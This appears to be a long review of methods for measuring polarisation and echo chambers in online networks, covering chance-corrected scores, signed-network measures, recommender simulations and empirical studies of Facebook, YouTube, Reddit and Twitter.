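The six-user network is small enough to do this exactly. There are 54 ways to draw seven links so that C and D have three each and the others have two each. When each of these networks is split into two groups of three with as few links between the groups as possible, the average E-I index is −0.33, so the corrected score is −0.71 + 0.33 = −0.38. Six of the 54 networks are as separate as the original, so chance alone would produce this much separation one time in nine. The second version of the correction gives −2, or two standard deviations below the average. On a bell curve, a score this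 low would occur one time in 44. Salloum and colleagues warn that shuffled scores need not follow a bell curve, and these clearly don't.

To test whether the correction helps, Salloum and colleagues needed to know which conversations were polarised. The 20 older networks already had labels. For the other 183, a researcher read samples of tweets and looked for signs such as us-versus-them language or strong criticism of opponents from both sides. About 47% of the networks were labelled polarised. Salloum and colleagues then measured how well each score separated polarised networks from the rest, using a Gini coefficient on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The raw scores had coefficients between 0.20 and 0.53. The correction raised these by 38% to 220%, depending on the score, and every corrected score did better than the best raw one. The two E-I indices, the simplest of the eight scores,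 were among the best after correction, so whether an auditor corrects the score matters more than which score they choose.

Garimella and colleagues reported that random walk controversy outperformed earlier measures, but *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks* (2020) found it no better than random choice at identifying controversial topics in Garimella's data. Salloum and colleagues reported a raw Gini coefficient of 0.34 for the measure, which is better than guessing but still poor.

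### What the correction leaves unsolved

A corrected score no longer has a natural scale, so a value such as 0.30 can't be judged high or low on its own. Salloum and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the raw score next to the value expected by chance.

The score expected by chance can also be calculated in more than one way. Preti and colleagues object that the analyst picks the null model after the fact, and that different choices give conflicting baselines. Studies also differ on whether the groups stay fixed during the shuffling. Preti and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and left them there, and modularity averaged zero. Salloum and colleagues let the algorithm look for new groups in each random network, and modularity reached 0.5. An auditor whose groups came from an algorithm needs the second procedure, because searching for groups can itself produce high scores.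 If the groups came from outside the network, such as from party membership, the first procedure is the fair comparison.

Preti and colleagues also tried the correction on artificial networks where the right answer is known. One was a ring in which every person's two neighbours belong to the other group. Its score should be negative, but the correction often pushed scores towards zero or above it. Their own measure, DSP, has the baseline built in. It models information spreading from every user instead of a few influencers, and compares how much reaches people from their own group with how much reaches them from the other. DSP stays close to zero on random networks, but on the Finnish Twitter networks it separated polarised from unpolarised conversations only about as well as random walk controversy did.

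Salloum and colleagues shuffled links between people, but in a network built from viewing data those links are by-products of shared videos, so the viewing log should be shuffled instead. For the six users, there are 80 arrangements of the log in which everyone watches as many videos as before and every video keeps its number of viewers. Projecting each arrangement onto a network of users and splitting that network into groups gives an average E-I index of −0.51, compared with −0.33 when links are shuffled. The corrected score therefore shrinks from −0.38 to −0.20, and a quarter of the arrangements are at least as separate as the real one. The averages differ because a video with three viewers always links them in a triangle. Shuffling links breaks up these triangles, which makes the real network look more unusual than it is.

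The evidence for the correction is also limited to political conversations on one platform, split into exactly two groups and labelled largely by the researchers. Even a perfect correction would remove only the effect of chance, so users who cluster by language or friendship would still produce a high score.

### When the same score fails on another platform

Impiccichè and Viviani (2025), in *Comparing Echo Chamber Detection Metrics*, applied 12 measures to six Twitter datasets and four from Reddit. On Twitter retweets, random walk controversy scores were higher for the three controversial hashtags (0.82 to 0.88) than for the two uncontroversial ones, #ultralive (0.63) and #nationalkissingday (0.38). But Salloum and colleagues found a score of 0.57 for the controversial #leadersdebate, which is lower than the score for #ultralive, so a threshold from one study could fail in another.

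On Reddit, the measure ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 for discussions of gun control, discrimination, party politics and vaccines. Impiccichè and Viviani do not conclude that Redditors agree on these topics, because they linked people who replied to each other, and a reply is often a challenge, whereas a retweet usually signals approval. The kind of link can matter even on the same platform. They cite an earlier finding by Conover and colleagues that left- and right-leaning Twitter users rarely retweeted each other but mentioned each other more often.

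Measures that combined links with text gave different results for Reddit. One of them, echo chamber risk, is a community's purity minus its conductance, where purity is how far its members share a label. Impiccichè and Viviani derived the labels by clustering what people wrote. They count it as a success that the two largest communities in the Reddit vaccine debate scored 0.89 and 0.86. But the Reddit data had no independent labels to check against, and clustering text can separate people by subject as easily as by opinion, so the result is less certain than the scores suggest. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, cites 2021 work by Cinelli and colleagues that found echo chambers on Facebook and Twitter but not on Reddit, so whether Reddit is divided still seems to depend on the measure.

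### Gardeners, football fans and rival campaigns

The scores in the table above depend only on the network's links, so they can't show whether the groups are opposed. Suppose item 1 in the six-user network is a video about pruning roses, item 2 is a football match and item 3 is a weather forecast. If items 1 and 2 were instead advertisements for two rival candidates, and item 3 were their televised debate, the links and every score would be the same. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the shuffled networks would be the same too.

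Guerra and colleagues compared networks from polarised and unpolarised settings and found that unpolarised ones can also split into fairly modular communities. They concluded that modularity is not a direct measure of antagonism. Interian and colleagues also warn against confusing community detection with measuring polarisation, but they define network polarisation as highly connected groups with weak connections between them, which would cover the gardeners and the football fans. Preti and colleagues describe a more troubling mistake, in which a marginalised group that keeps to itself for mutual support could look polarised and a government could use the score as a pretext for repressing it.

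The score can also understate how opposed the groups are. Salloum and colleagues require a link to represent something positive, such as friendship or endorsement, and watching a video is weaker evidence of that than retweeting it. If D, E and F watch the rival's advertisement to mock it, the two camps will share more videos and look less separate, even though they may have become more hostile.

### Adding opinions

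Stance labels, which record each user's position on an issue, are one way to tell the two cases apart. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *JECHO*, give each user an opinion between −1 and 1 and set three conditions for an echo chamber. Opinions within the group must vary little, their average must be far from the whole population's, and the group must have few links to outsiders relative to the links inside it.

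If A, B and C each hold an opinion of 0.8 and D, E and F each hold −0.8, each group is uniform and lies 0.8 from the overall average. If all six hold 0.8, the links are unchanged, but each group's distance from the average is zero and neither qualifies. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023) instead use a single measure of distance across the network that combines how extreme opinions are with how people with similar opinions cluster.

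*Opinion dynamics* describes a simpler test, which measures whether people's opinions correlate with those of their neighbours in the network. If an analyst working from a viewing log infers opinions from the videos people watched, people who share videos will share an opinion by construction, and the correlation will be meaningless. The opinion labels have to come from another source, such as what users write. Even good labels can only show that people disagree, not that they dislike each other.

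### Adding hostility

Signed networks come closer to recording hostility, because each link is marked positive or negative depending on whether two people approve of each other or clash. *Unpacking polarization* (2023) separates two properties of these networks. Antagonism is the overall tendency towards negative interaction, and alignment is the extent to which positive links fall within groups and negative links fall between them. A network fits the popular picture of hostile camps only if both are high. If alignment is high but antagonism is low, the network is an echo chamber without hostility. Antagonism can also be high with little alignment, when people quarrel but not along group lines.

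*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) turns these ideas into formulas. Antagonism is the share of links that are negative. For alignment, a link counts as frustrated if it is negative within a group or positive between groups. An algorithm looks for the grouping that leaves the fewest frustrated links, then repeats the search on 100 networks with the same links but with the signs shuffled among them:

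alignment = 1 − (frustrated links in the real network / average in the shuffled networks)

If C and D clash and the other six links in the example are positive, grouping the users by triangle leaves no frustrated link, so alignment is 1. If A and B clash instead, even the best grouping leaves one frustrated link. That minimum averages 6/7 over all possible placements of the one negative sign, so alignment is 1 − 7/6 = −0.17. Antagonism is 0.14 in both cases. The gardeners and football fans have no negative links, so their antagonism is zero and their alignment is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

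Adding signs to the links does not solve the statistical problems. *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures* (2026) compared several signed scores with basic network features across 24 windows of data. One score mostly followed the number of users and links. Another, which divided frustration by the number of links, followed the average number of links per user. A version that used cycles in the network as its reference was less closely tied to these features.

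A viewing log contains no negative links, so the analyst has to use other records to tell whether links are positive or negative. The boundary between the groups is a natural place to look. Boundary polarisation counts only links, so it stays at 0.17 whether C and D are friends or enemies. But if both watched the televised debate, the platform may also have records of who disliked it, who replied to whom and in what tone. The tone is essential because angry and friendly replies between groups both count as engagement.

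Surveys can ask people directly what they think of the other side. Researchers traditionally used them to study polarisation, mainly to see how widely opinions spread and whether they clustered at two extremes. Surveys cost far more than a network score, and linking the answers to viewing records requires consent, which the most hostile users may be the least willing to give. Build Up's *The Polarization Footprint Methodology* (2025) offers a cheaper way to rank platforms by affective polarisation (dislike between groups), using the content and relationships that researchers can observe on each platform. It aims to establish only the minimum amount present, which is sensible because much hostility never appears in public posts.

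### Looking for one hostile group

In September 2026, Bexeit, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Objective of Echo Chamber Detection*, argued that community detection is the wrong tool for finding echo chambers, even with signed links. Their objective for a candidate group is

score = sum of link weights inside the group − sum of link weights between the group and outsiders

A link's weight is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, so agreement inside the group and disagreement with outsiders both raise the score. The community-detection objective used for comparison adds a third term, the sum of link weights among the outsiders.

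The third term matters when the outsiders share only their opposition to the group. If every link in the six-user network has a weight of 1 or −1, and C and D clash, the group A, B, C scores 3 + 1 = 4 on the new objective and 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 on the community-detection one. If D, E and F also clash with each other, the second score drops to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, while the first stays at 4. A close-knit group of conspiracy theorists facing a public that argues about everything would look like this, and a method that requires two cohesive sides could overlook it. The community-detection objective also gives the same score to a group and to everyone outside it, so the score doesn't show which of them is the echo chamber.

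The new objective doesn't correct for chance, and it still rewards isolation. With no negative links, the three gardeners score 3 − 1 = 2, and they would score 3 if they shared nothing with the football fans. An auditor should look at a group's disagreement with outsiders minus its agreement with them, because the group can score higher than its internal agreement only if that difference is positive.

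Bexeit and colleagues' tests are less convincing than the argument. Their algorithm approximates the best group of a size fixed in advance, and they compared it with six community-detection methods, trimming each method's result to the same size. Their algorithm's group had the most positive internal links on five of six datasets, but the objective also counts links to outsiders. If each link has a weight of one, the counts they publish for a Russia–Ukraine dataset with 246 users give their group a score of 38 − 120 + 17 = −65, while the group from a signed version of the Louvain algorithm scores 15 − 8 + 1 = 8. On the same assumption, at least one other method scores higher than theirs on four of the six datasets, which suggests that the search needs improvement even if the objective is sound.

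They also checked the Russia–Ukraine group against a list of suspended accounts that the algorithms had not used. On average, the group's members exchanged 2.7 more replies with suspended users than non-members did. The difference was 2.2 for the best competing algorithm. These are counts rather than shares, so some of the difference may only reflect that the group's members were more active.

An auditor using the objective needs signed links on a particular topic and must choose the group size beforehand. Each run finds a single group. Three of the six test datasets, including the two largest, contained no negative links, so the method could find closed groups in them but not hostile ones. A viewing log has the same limitation until someone adds dislikes, replies or another record of disagreement.

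## Simulations that change the feed and keep the users the same

A score for the gap between two groups doesn't show what caused the gap. A platform's log mixes users' tastes with the effects of past feeds, and nobody can rerun last year with a different ranking model. In a simulation, a modeller can write one rule for how users choose and another for how the feed picks items, then rerun it with the same users, changing only the feed's rule. If the users end up more clustered, and repeated runs rule out chance, the new rule is the cause.

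This certainty applies only to the simulated users. A simulation can show that a feed could split an audience and under what conditions, but the result applies to a real feed only to the extent that real users and ranking models behave like the simulated ones.

### Users with no tastes of their own

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, simulated people who have no preferences at all. Everyone starts with the same tiny click count for every item. At each step one random user clicks something, and the feed alone sets the odds. It uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose:

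P(u clicks i) = Σᵥ [ s(u,v)^α / Σ_w s(u,w)^α ] × [ r(v,i)^β / Σⱼ r(v,j)^β ]

Here r(v,i) is the number of times user v has clicked item i, and s(u,v) is the cosine similarity between the clicks of users u and v. The exponent α sets how much weight the most similar users get, and β sets how much weight each user's favourites get. The sum over v includes u's own past clicks.

To see what β does, take a user whose feed depends only on their own history, with 60% of clicks on cookery and 40% on football. If β is 1, the next click is cookery with probability 60%. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and if β is 0.5, it is 55%. Above 1, small leads therefore grow until one item takes everything, and below 1 they fade. In large populations the model has three outcomes:

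- Disorder (β below 1): everyone clicks all items equally often.
- Consensus (β above 1, α below 1): everyone ends up on the same item.
- Polarisation (both above 1): each user ends up on a single item, but not all on the same one.

Consensus remains possible when α is above 1, but it becomes very unlikely as the population grows. At infinite α, each user depends only on their own past, so the probability that N users all settle on the same item out of M is M^(1 − N). This is one half for two users and two items, and one in 10,000 for five users and ten items.

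Since the users started out identical, all of the clustering came from the feed and the luck of the first clicks. "Polarisation" here means that users consume less variety and have less in common with other groups, not that they disagree. At infinite α, two users in the same group may share only a first click made by chance.

Standard collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, which is on the boundary between these outcomes. With these values, users develop favourites but keep exploring, so the method does not necessarily trap them.

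Bellina and colleagues also compared the model with listening histories from the music site last.fm, using samples of 1,000 to 5,000 listeners. With β set to 1, the model fit best when α was between 1.74 and 1.98, though the match was only partial. They interpret α as a measure of how much filtering listeners were exposed to. This interpretation seems too strong, because fans of one genre play the same artists whether or not a feed suggests them. The model leaves out personal preferences, as Bellina and colleagues acknowledge, so similarity that comes from shared taste is counted as an effect of the recommender.

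### Users who drift towards what they see

Lee (2024), in *Is Polarization an Inevitable Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?*, gives each user a position on a plane and lets the feed move it. The users start as a single cloud, densest in the middle. One in ten users creates content, which appears at the creator's current position and fades over about ten rounds. In each round, the feed offers every user the nearest 5% to 50% of the content. The user moves between 1% and 5% of the way towards the median of that content, with a small random nudge. Lee tabulates ten runs with 1,000 users each, and in every run the users had formed two or three clusters after 500 rounds.

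These clusters are tight, and a separation score such as the silhouette would be high, but most users ended up closer to one another than they began. Two random users in a starting cloud of this shape are 1.77 units apart on average, whereas the average distance between cluster centres in the ten runs was between 0.54 and 1.40.

Lee published no comparison with a different feed. If the feed offered random content instead, everyone would drift towards roughly the same median, and the cloud would probably shrink into one cluster. The similarity rule is therefore the likely cause of the split, but a control run would have been better evidence. Lee also proves that a simplified version with fixed creators can't have more clusters than creators. That limit allows for a single cluster, so the proof doesn't show that polarisation is inevitable.

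In the model of Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, users also have friends and some resistance to change. Each user's opinion follows the rule

new opinion = (1 − λ) × (w₁ × own current opinion + w₂ × creator's opinion + w₃ × friends' average opinion) + λ × initial opinion

where λ is the user's stubbornness and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a user starts at 0.2 with λ = 0.25, watches a creator at 0.6 and has friends who average −0.2. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the user moves to 0.23, towards the creator. If the creator's and friends' weights change places, the user moves to 0.17, towards the friends. Creators adapt as well, by shifting towards the opinions of their audience.

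Schüepp and colleagues compared two kinds of feed in a simulation with 600 users, 50 creators and about 11 connections per user. A "greedy" feed offers each user the five creators closest to the user's own opinion. The alternative selects creators close to the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the social network. The study measured clustering by the silhouette score and satisfaction by how close the content was to the user's opinion. The greedy feed produced distinct clusters around creators. Averaging over six steps reduced the clustering but greatly lowered satisfaction. Averaging over three steps gave the best balance, since it greatly reduced clustering and kept satisfaction high.

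Clustering also fell when users had about 21 connections instead of 11, even under the greedy feed. The same ranking model could therefore produce more clustering among people with few friends on the platform than among people with many.

The trade-off between satisfaction and clustering comes partly from how the model defines satisfaction. Satisfaction is the closeness between a user and the recommended creator, so at any given moment, recommending anyone but the closest creator lowers it. Simulated users therefore can't enjoy disagreement. Schüepp and colleagues also prove that more influence from friends means less from recommended content, but this follows directly from using weights that add up to 1.

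### Shoppers who can ignore the feed

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used five years of real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. The model was set up with six months of the data, and the simulation then ran for two years. On each simulated day, the same customers shopped as on the real day and bought the same number of items, but the model determined what they bought.

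For each purchase, the shopper follows the recommender with probability η and picks from its top 20 categories. Otherwise the shopper chooses from a personal list drawn 40% from the most popular categories overall, 40% from the shopper's own favourites and 20% from categories new to them. Every month the recommender retrains on the latest purchases, including those it influenced. At η = 0 the feed has no effect, which provides the control run that Lee's design lacks.

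The same shoppers became more alike under some of the seven recommenders and less alike under others. Barlacchi and colleagues measured the overlap between shoppers by the average Jaccard index, the share of two people's combined categories that both had bought from. As η rose to 1, overlap increased by up to 110% with LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. With NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven, overlap fell by up to 33%.

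Every recommender led individual shoppers to spread their purchases more evenly across categories. Most of them also made total demand more concentrated, because they led different people to the same popular categories. An auditor who measured only the variety within each user's purchases would have seen an improvement and missed this concentration.

The average overlap can't show whether shoppers formed groups. Suppose four shoppers buy two items each. If each buys one item that everyone buys and one that nobody else does, the average overlap is 0.33. If they form two pairs, where the shoppers in each pair buy the same two items and the pairs share none, the average is also 0.33. The fall under NeuMF could therefore mean that shoppers split into groups or that each shopper's purchases became less like everyone else's.

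### Why the results differ

A feed that favours what is popular with everyone pulls users together, as LightGCN did and as Bellina and colleagues' model does when α is low and β is high. Groups can drift apart when the feed instead favours what is popular among similar users. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated a TikTok-style endless video feed and found that giving weight to viral content could reduce polarisation.

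The models also differ in what influences users besides the feed. Bellina and colleagues include no other influence, and Lee includes only random nudges. Schüepp and colleagues add friends and stubbornness, while Barlacchi and colleagues let shoppers ignore the recommender. Leaving out more of these influences will make the feed appear responsible for more of the clustering.

A feed's effect can depend on how divided its users already are. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated algorithms that suggest whom to follow. Each time a user followed someone new, they dropped an old contact at random, which kept the number of links constant. The algorithms strengthened echo chambers only if users already tended to follow like-minded people. If the network was already segregated, they added little or even reversed the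 effect. Davidson and Ye similarly found that their feed could polarise a neutral population but did not make a polarised one worse. An audit in a deeply divided country might therefore find no effect from a feed that would split a less divided one.

### Camps without a ranking model

Some models produce camps with no recommender at all. In the bounded confidence model, one of the two opinion models that Cinus and colleagues used, people listen only to those whose opinions are already close to theirs. Suppose five people hold opinions of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and each ignores anyone more than 0.3 away. The person at 0.25 talks to the one at 0 and moves halfway, to 0.125. The person at 0.75 talks to the one at 1 and moves to 0.875. The person in the middle is now 0.375 from the nearest neighbour on either side, too far for them to listen to each other, so the group stays permanently split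 into three camps.

Cinus and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Sasahara and colleagues, in which a small bias in users' own behaviour was enough to segregate a social network. A simulation that ends in clusters is therefore weak evidence that the feed caused them, unless the same users end up less clustered without it.

Newer simulations use language models to play the users. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) does this to test proposed reforms. These agents can read and write posts, but their preferences are harder to know, which removes part of the advantage of simulating. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 such agents reacted to real posts from X. Moving verified news up the feed raised their engagement with news more than adding news did. The effect of adding news went in the same direction as in a comparable study with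 people. That agreement is encouraging for simulating simple responses to a feed, but it provides little evidence about whether such agents would form realistic communities.

### A model fitted to Italian Twitter

Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to the monthly retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022 instead of inventing a population. In their Exposure-Engagement model, the feed first shows a user a post, and the user then decides whether to retweet it. Six parameters control these two stages.

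| Parameter | What it controls | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Extra posts a user views for each retweet made last month | Fairly stable |
| b | Posts that every user views regardless of activity | Varies most |
| α | How much the most similar users shape the feed | Above 1 |
| β | How strongly the feed favours those users' favourite accounts | Below 1 |
| γ | How much frequent posting raises an account's visibility | Below 1 |
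| δ | How closely retweeting follows last month's habits | Below 1 |

The model first estimates how many posts a user views in a month:

views = a × (user's retweets last month) + b

It then divides those views among the accounts. The share that goes to an account is proportional to

(account's posts this month)^γ × Σᵥ s(u,v)^α × (share of v's retweets last month that went to the account)^β

The sum adapts the collaborative-filtering rule of Bellina and colleagues, with similarity again measured by the cosine. Finally, the chance that the user retweets a viewed post is

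(user's retweets of the account last month / account's posts last month)^δ

Multiplying the three results gives the expected number of retweets for each user and account. For each month, Pisani and colleagues searched for the six values that brought these expected numbers closest to the real ones. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale so that a few very active users would not dominate. In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model beat a forecast that everyone would repeat the previous month's retweets. The exception was March 2020, when Covid-19 broke out in Italy.

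### Switching to a chronological feed

Pisani and colleagues could change the feed without changing the users because the two have separate parameters. In their chronological feed, users see only accounts they retweeted in the previous month, and see each account in proportion to how much it posts. This corresponds to α going to infinity, β going to zero and γ becoming 1. The number of views and the users' retweeting habits stay as fitted.

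This example shows how a chronological feed can reduce segregation. Accounts A and B each post 100 times a month. Last month user 1 retweeted A nine times and B once, and user 2 did the reverse. If δ is 0.5, user 1 retweets 30% of the posts seen from A and 10% of those from B. Suppose each user views 100 posts, and a ranked feed divides them in proportion to the user's past retweets. User 1 sees 90 posts from A and 10 from B, and retweets 27 and 1 of them. Under a chronological feed, user 1 sees 50 from each and retweets 15 and 5.

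User 2's numbers are the same with the two accounts swapped, so the cosine overlap between the accounts' audiences rises from 0.07 to 0.60. Each user sees more of the account they like less, but their opinions of both accounts haven't changed. Total retweets per user fall from 28 to 20.

In the full simulation, Pisani and colleagues ran the fitted model 10,000 times for each month under each feed. They measured segregation by the modularity of the network linking accounts with overlapping audiences. They also tested two measures against misinformation. Prebunking uses short videos to warn people about manipulation techniques, and accuracy prompts ask people to think about whether content is true. Both affect only how users respond to untrustworthy sources. The last row of the table shows a ranked feed they designed, which halves α and γ.

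| Change, applied to all users | Retweets per user per month | Modularity | Runs in which modularity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | 46% |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | Almost none | 49% |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | −0.11 | 100% |
| Ranked feed with α and γ halved | +3.8 | −0.01 | 76% |

Neither of the measures against misinformation changed segregation noticeably, because modularity fell in only about half of the runs, as it would with no effect. The chronological feed reduced modularity by 0.11 on average. Modularity still fell in 86% of runs when only a random 10% of users had that feed. The chronological feed also spread each user's attention over the equivalent of about one more account, out of the 75 to 90 in the data.

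Any loss of engagement was small, and in about a third of runs engagement rose. The redesigned ranked feed raised engagement in every run, which makes it more attractive to a company, but it reduced segregation only about a tenth as much. Pisani and colleagues chose the factor of two as an illustration, so a better setting may exist.

### How far the result can be trusted

The simulation matches the real months less closely on segregation than on engagement. The correlation between simulated and real values is 0.61 for modularity, the measure of segregation, and 0.86 for engagement. The simulation therefore accounts for a little over a third of the month-to-month variation in segregation. It also produces a more segregated debate than the real one, so Pisani and colleagues compare simulated feeds only with each other.

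They estimate that a real difference of 1 in modularity between months corresponds to a simulated difference of 1.20 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.93). If changes to the feed scale in the same way, the simulated drop of 0.11 would mean a real drop of about 0.09 (0.06 to 0.23 across the interval). Neither this range nor the 86% accounts for errors in the fitted parameters or the model's structure, so the 86% is not the probability that a real rollout would work. The 86% also depends on the 10% being a random sample, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't.

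Some of the drop may be an artifact of the score, because raw modularity tends to fall as a network gains links. Users who spread their retweets more evenly create more and stronger overlaps between accounts, and Pisani and colleagues did not subtract a shuffled baseline to correct for this.

A bigger problem is that if a user didn't retweet an account last month, the model sets the chance of retweeting it this month to zero. Simulated users can therefore lose sources but never gain them. In the example above, if user 1 had never retweeted B, and user 2 had never retweeted A, the overlap would be zero under either feed. The chronological feed can only strengthen existing ties between camps.

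The simulated ranked feed can show users unfamiliar accounts, but those accounts can never persuade them. On a real platform, such recommendations might introduce users to the other side or lead them deeper into their own. The model excludes both possibilities, so the direction of the resulting error is unknown. It also keeps the accounts' posting fixed and restarts from real data each month, so politicians cannot adapt and small changes have no time to build up. Field experiments can capture some of these reactions, but they usually measure individuals rather than the whole network.

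The most serious doubt is that Pisani and colleagues never observed exposure. They had retweet counts, which reflect the number of views multiplied by the chance that a viewer retweets. Ten retweets could come from 100 views and a 10% chance of retweeting, or from 50 views and a 20% chance. The model separates the two factors through the form of its equations, and a good fit to the retweets doesn't prove that it separates them correctly.

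People also choose what they see. A user who visits a favourite politician's profile every morning will view many of that politician's posts under any ranking model. The equations have no term for such visits, so these views may be counted as the recommender's effect. If so, the simulated switch to a chronological feed removes the effect of the user's habit along with that of the ranking, and the drop in modularity includes both. To separate the two, researchers would need the platform's records of which posts it showed to each user and how the user reached them.

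## Clusters found in the logs of real platforms

Researchers who look for clusters in real consumption data nearly always find them, but the kinds of clusters vary. Algorithms that group people or pages by behaviour alone tend to find clusters based on places and hobbies, along with a few political camps. The most sharply opposed camps appear in research that labelled the two sides before counting anyone.

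### Which news pages share an audience

The largest dataset came from Facebook. In *Anatomy of news consumption on Facebook*, Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues (2017) collected the likes and comments that 376 million users left on the pages of 920 English-language news outlets between 2010 and 2015. They linked two pages if the same person had liked both, and weighted each link by the number of people who had. They searched for communities with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises modularity most.

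Most users kept to one community of pages, whereas a null model with randomly distributed activity spread them across several. The most active users concentrated on the fewest outlets. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that selective exposure, people's preference for sources that suit them, dominates news consumption on Facebook.

Some of this structure was geographical. The Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of pages that two groupings treat alike (together in both or apart in both), was 0.71 between the communities and the pages' locations. The plain form of this index doesn't correct for chance agreement, and two unrelated divisions into five equal groups already agree on 68% of pairs. Geography therefore seems to have played a part, but how large a part is unclear from this figure. Comparing users with random activity doesn't remove the effect of geography, because someone who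 reads only Australian newspapers is far from random without belonging to any political camp.

To explain the communities, Schmidt and colleagues adapted the bounded confidence model to users who like or ignore news pages. In the model, communities formed without any recommender, so users' choices alone could have produced the pattern. But Facebook's ranking may also have contributed, because it helped determine which posts people had the chance to like. A follow-up, *Selective Exposure shapes the Facebook News Diet* (2019), grouped 50,000 posts by topic and examined how 14 million users divided their attention among the topics, which is a closer measure of what people read than a list of pages.

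Visits to news sites showed less division. Yang, Majó-Vázquez and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to news grows less fragmented with an increase in mobile access*, used a panel of about 250,000 Americans to count how many people visited both outlets in each pair of 424 news outlets, for each month from October 2014 to December 2018. They did not divide the outlets into communities. Outlets with politically similar audiences shared more visitors, but politics explained at most 16% of the variation in overlap, and less than 4% when only the strongest links counted. People of different politics visited the same large mainstream outlets, although more than half of the US online population read no online news at all.

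Yang and colleagues counted visits to whole sites, so their data would not show political separation within a site. For example, a conservative who reads a newspaper's football coverage and a liberal who reads its editorials count as a shared audience.

### Camps that researchers defined in advance

In *Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube*, Bessi, Zollo and colleagues (2016) started from two opposed camps, choosing 413 American Facebook pages devoted either to science news or to conspiracy theories. They took the pages' posts from 2010 to 2014 that linked to YouTube videos, about 17,000 videos, and calculated how one-sided the activity of each of some 12 million users was. On Facebook, 93.6% of users directed more than 95% of their activity to one camp, and on YouTube 87.8% did.

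These percentages are easy to misread because the calculation covered the whole sample, including users who left only one comment and were therefore 100% one-sided. It also left out all other activity, so a user who commented on one conspiracy video and 300 cookery videos would count as fully polarised.

*Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube* began with labelled political channels and used individuals' browsing records from 2016 to 2019. Political news made up only 11% of what these people consumed on YouTube, and mainstream, largely centrist sources dominated that news. The small far-right audience was more engaged, and more likely to keep coming back, than the audience for any other category.

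Reddit users sort themselves into named discussion groups called subreddits. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) analysed 5.1 billion comments made by 34.7 million people in the 10,006 largest subreddits from 2005 to 2018. Waller and Anderson adapted software that learns the meanings of words from their contexts, replacing words with subreddits and contexts with commenters. The software places two subreddits close together if similar people comment in both, regardless of the language they use.

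Waller and Anderson then defined a political direction by averaging the line from r/democrats to r/Conservative with the lines between nine similar pairs of subreddits that an algorithm selected. A subreddit's position along this direction is its partisan score. Among subreddits that declare a political affiliation, the scores correlated with it at 0.92. For subreddits about cities, the correlation with the local Republican margin in 2016 was only 0.39, so the scores place political subreddits better than ordinary ones.

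The most left-wing subreddits contained 8% of political comments, but people who commented in them made 44% of their political comments there on average. For the most right-wing subreddits, the figures were 16% and 62%. People on both sides therefore commented disproportionately in their own side's subreddits, though even the right-wing commenters made more than a third of their political comments elsewhere on average.

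### Communities set beside recommendations

None of this research shows what a recommender contributed. Grossetti, du Mouza and Travers (2019), in *Community-based Recommendations on Twitter*, came closer by detecting communities and then checking where recommended posts came from. They applied the Louvain algorithm to 2.2 million Twitter users and 325 million follower links, and found 105 communities with more than 100 users. They labelled each community using the most common terms among its most-followed accounts, with labels such as Sports, Detroit, Christian, Wedding and Furry. Democrats and Republicans each had a community, as did dozens of other groups.

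About 40% of retweeted tweets stayed in the community where they began, and another 40% reached only one other community. Grossetti and colleagues then ran three recommenders on the data, including GraphJet, which Twitter had developed. On average, 23% of GraphJet's recommendations came from the user's own community, and the share was lower for the other two.

Averages could hide users whose choices narrowed, so Grossetti and colleagues compared the mix of communities in each person's likes with the mix in their recommendations. For 30% of users, the recommendations were less varied than the likes. The paper's best-known result is that filter bubbles affect up to 10% of users, but this depends on where the researchers set the threshold. They placed it at a bend in the curve, and about 10% of users fell below it. In their main test, the share of users affected ranged from 2.7% to 10% depending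 on the recommender, and over 70% of those affected were relatively inactive users, for whom a recommender has little data.

Twitter's users never saw these recommendations, because the researchers generated them afterwards from old data. The researchers compared the recommendations with likes from people who had been using Twitter's own feed. If that feed had already narrowed what someone liked, a recommender that matched those likes would look harmless.

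Steindl asked whether recommenders serve some communities of Der Standard readers better than others. He took the communities from the network on which his two detection algorithms agreed best, trained several recommenders on the articles people had read, and compared the accuracy and variety of the recommendations across communities. The gaps between communities depended considerably on the recommender and the measure. They are evidence about unequal service, but they don't show whether recommenders separate the communities, because a recommender could serve two communities equally well while giving them nothing in common, or serve one badly by recommending the other's favourites.

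### Short video and donated histories

Since 2025, much of the new work has been on short video and other platforms where people watch videos more than they follow accounts. Researchers have also begun to ask users for their data instead of collecting public likes. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) combines the viewing behaviour of 10,000 volunteers with their personal attributes and the videos themselves. Earlier public datasets usually lacked at least one of these, which made it hard to tell whether the users in a cluster shared a viewpoint, an age group or a sense of humour.

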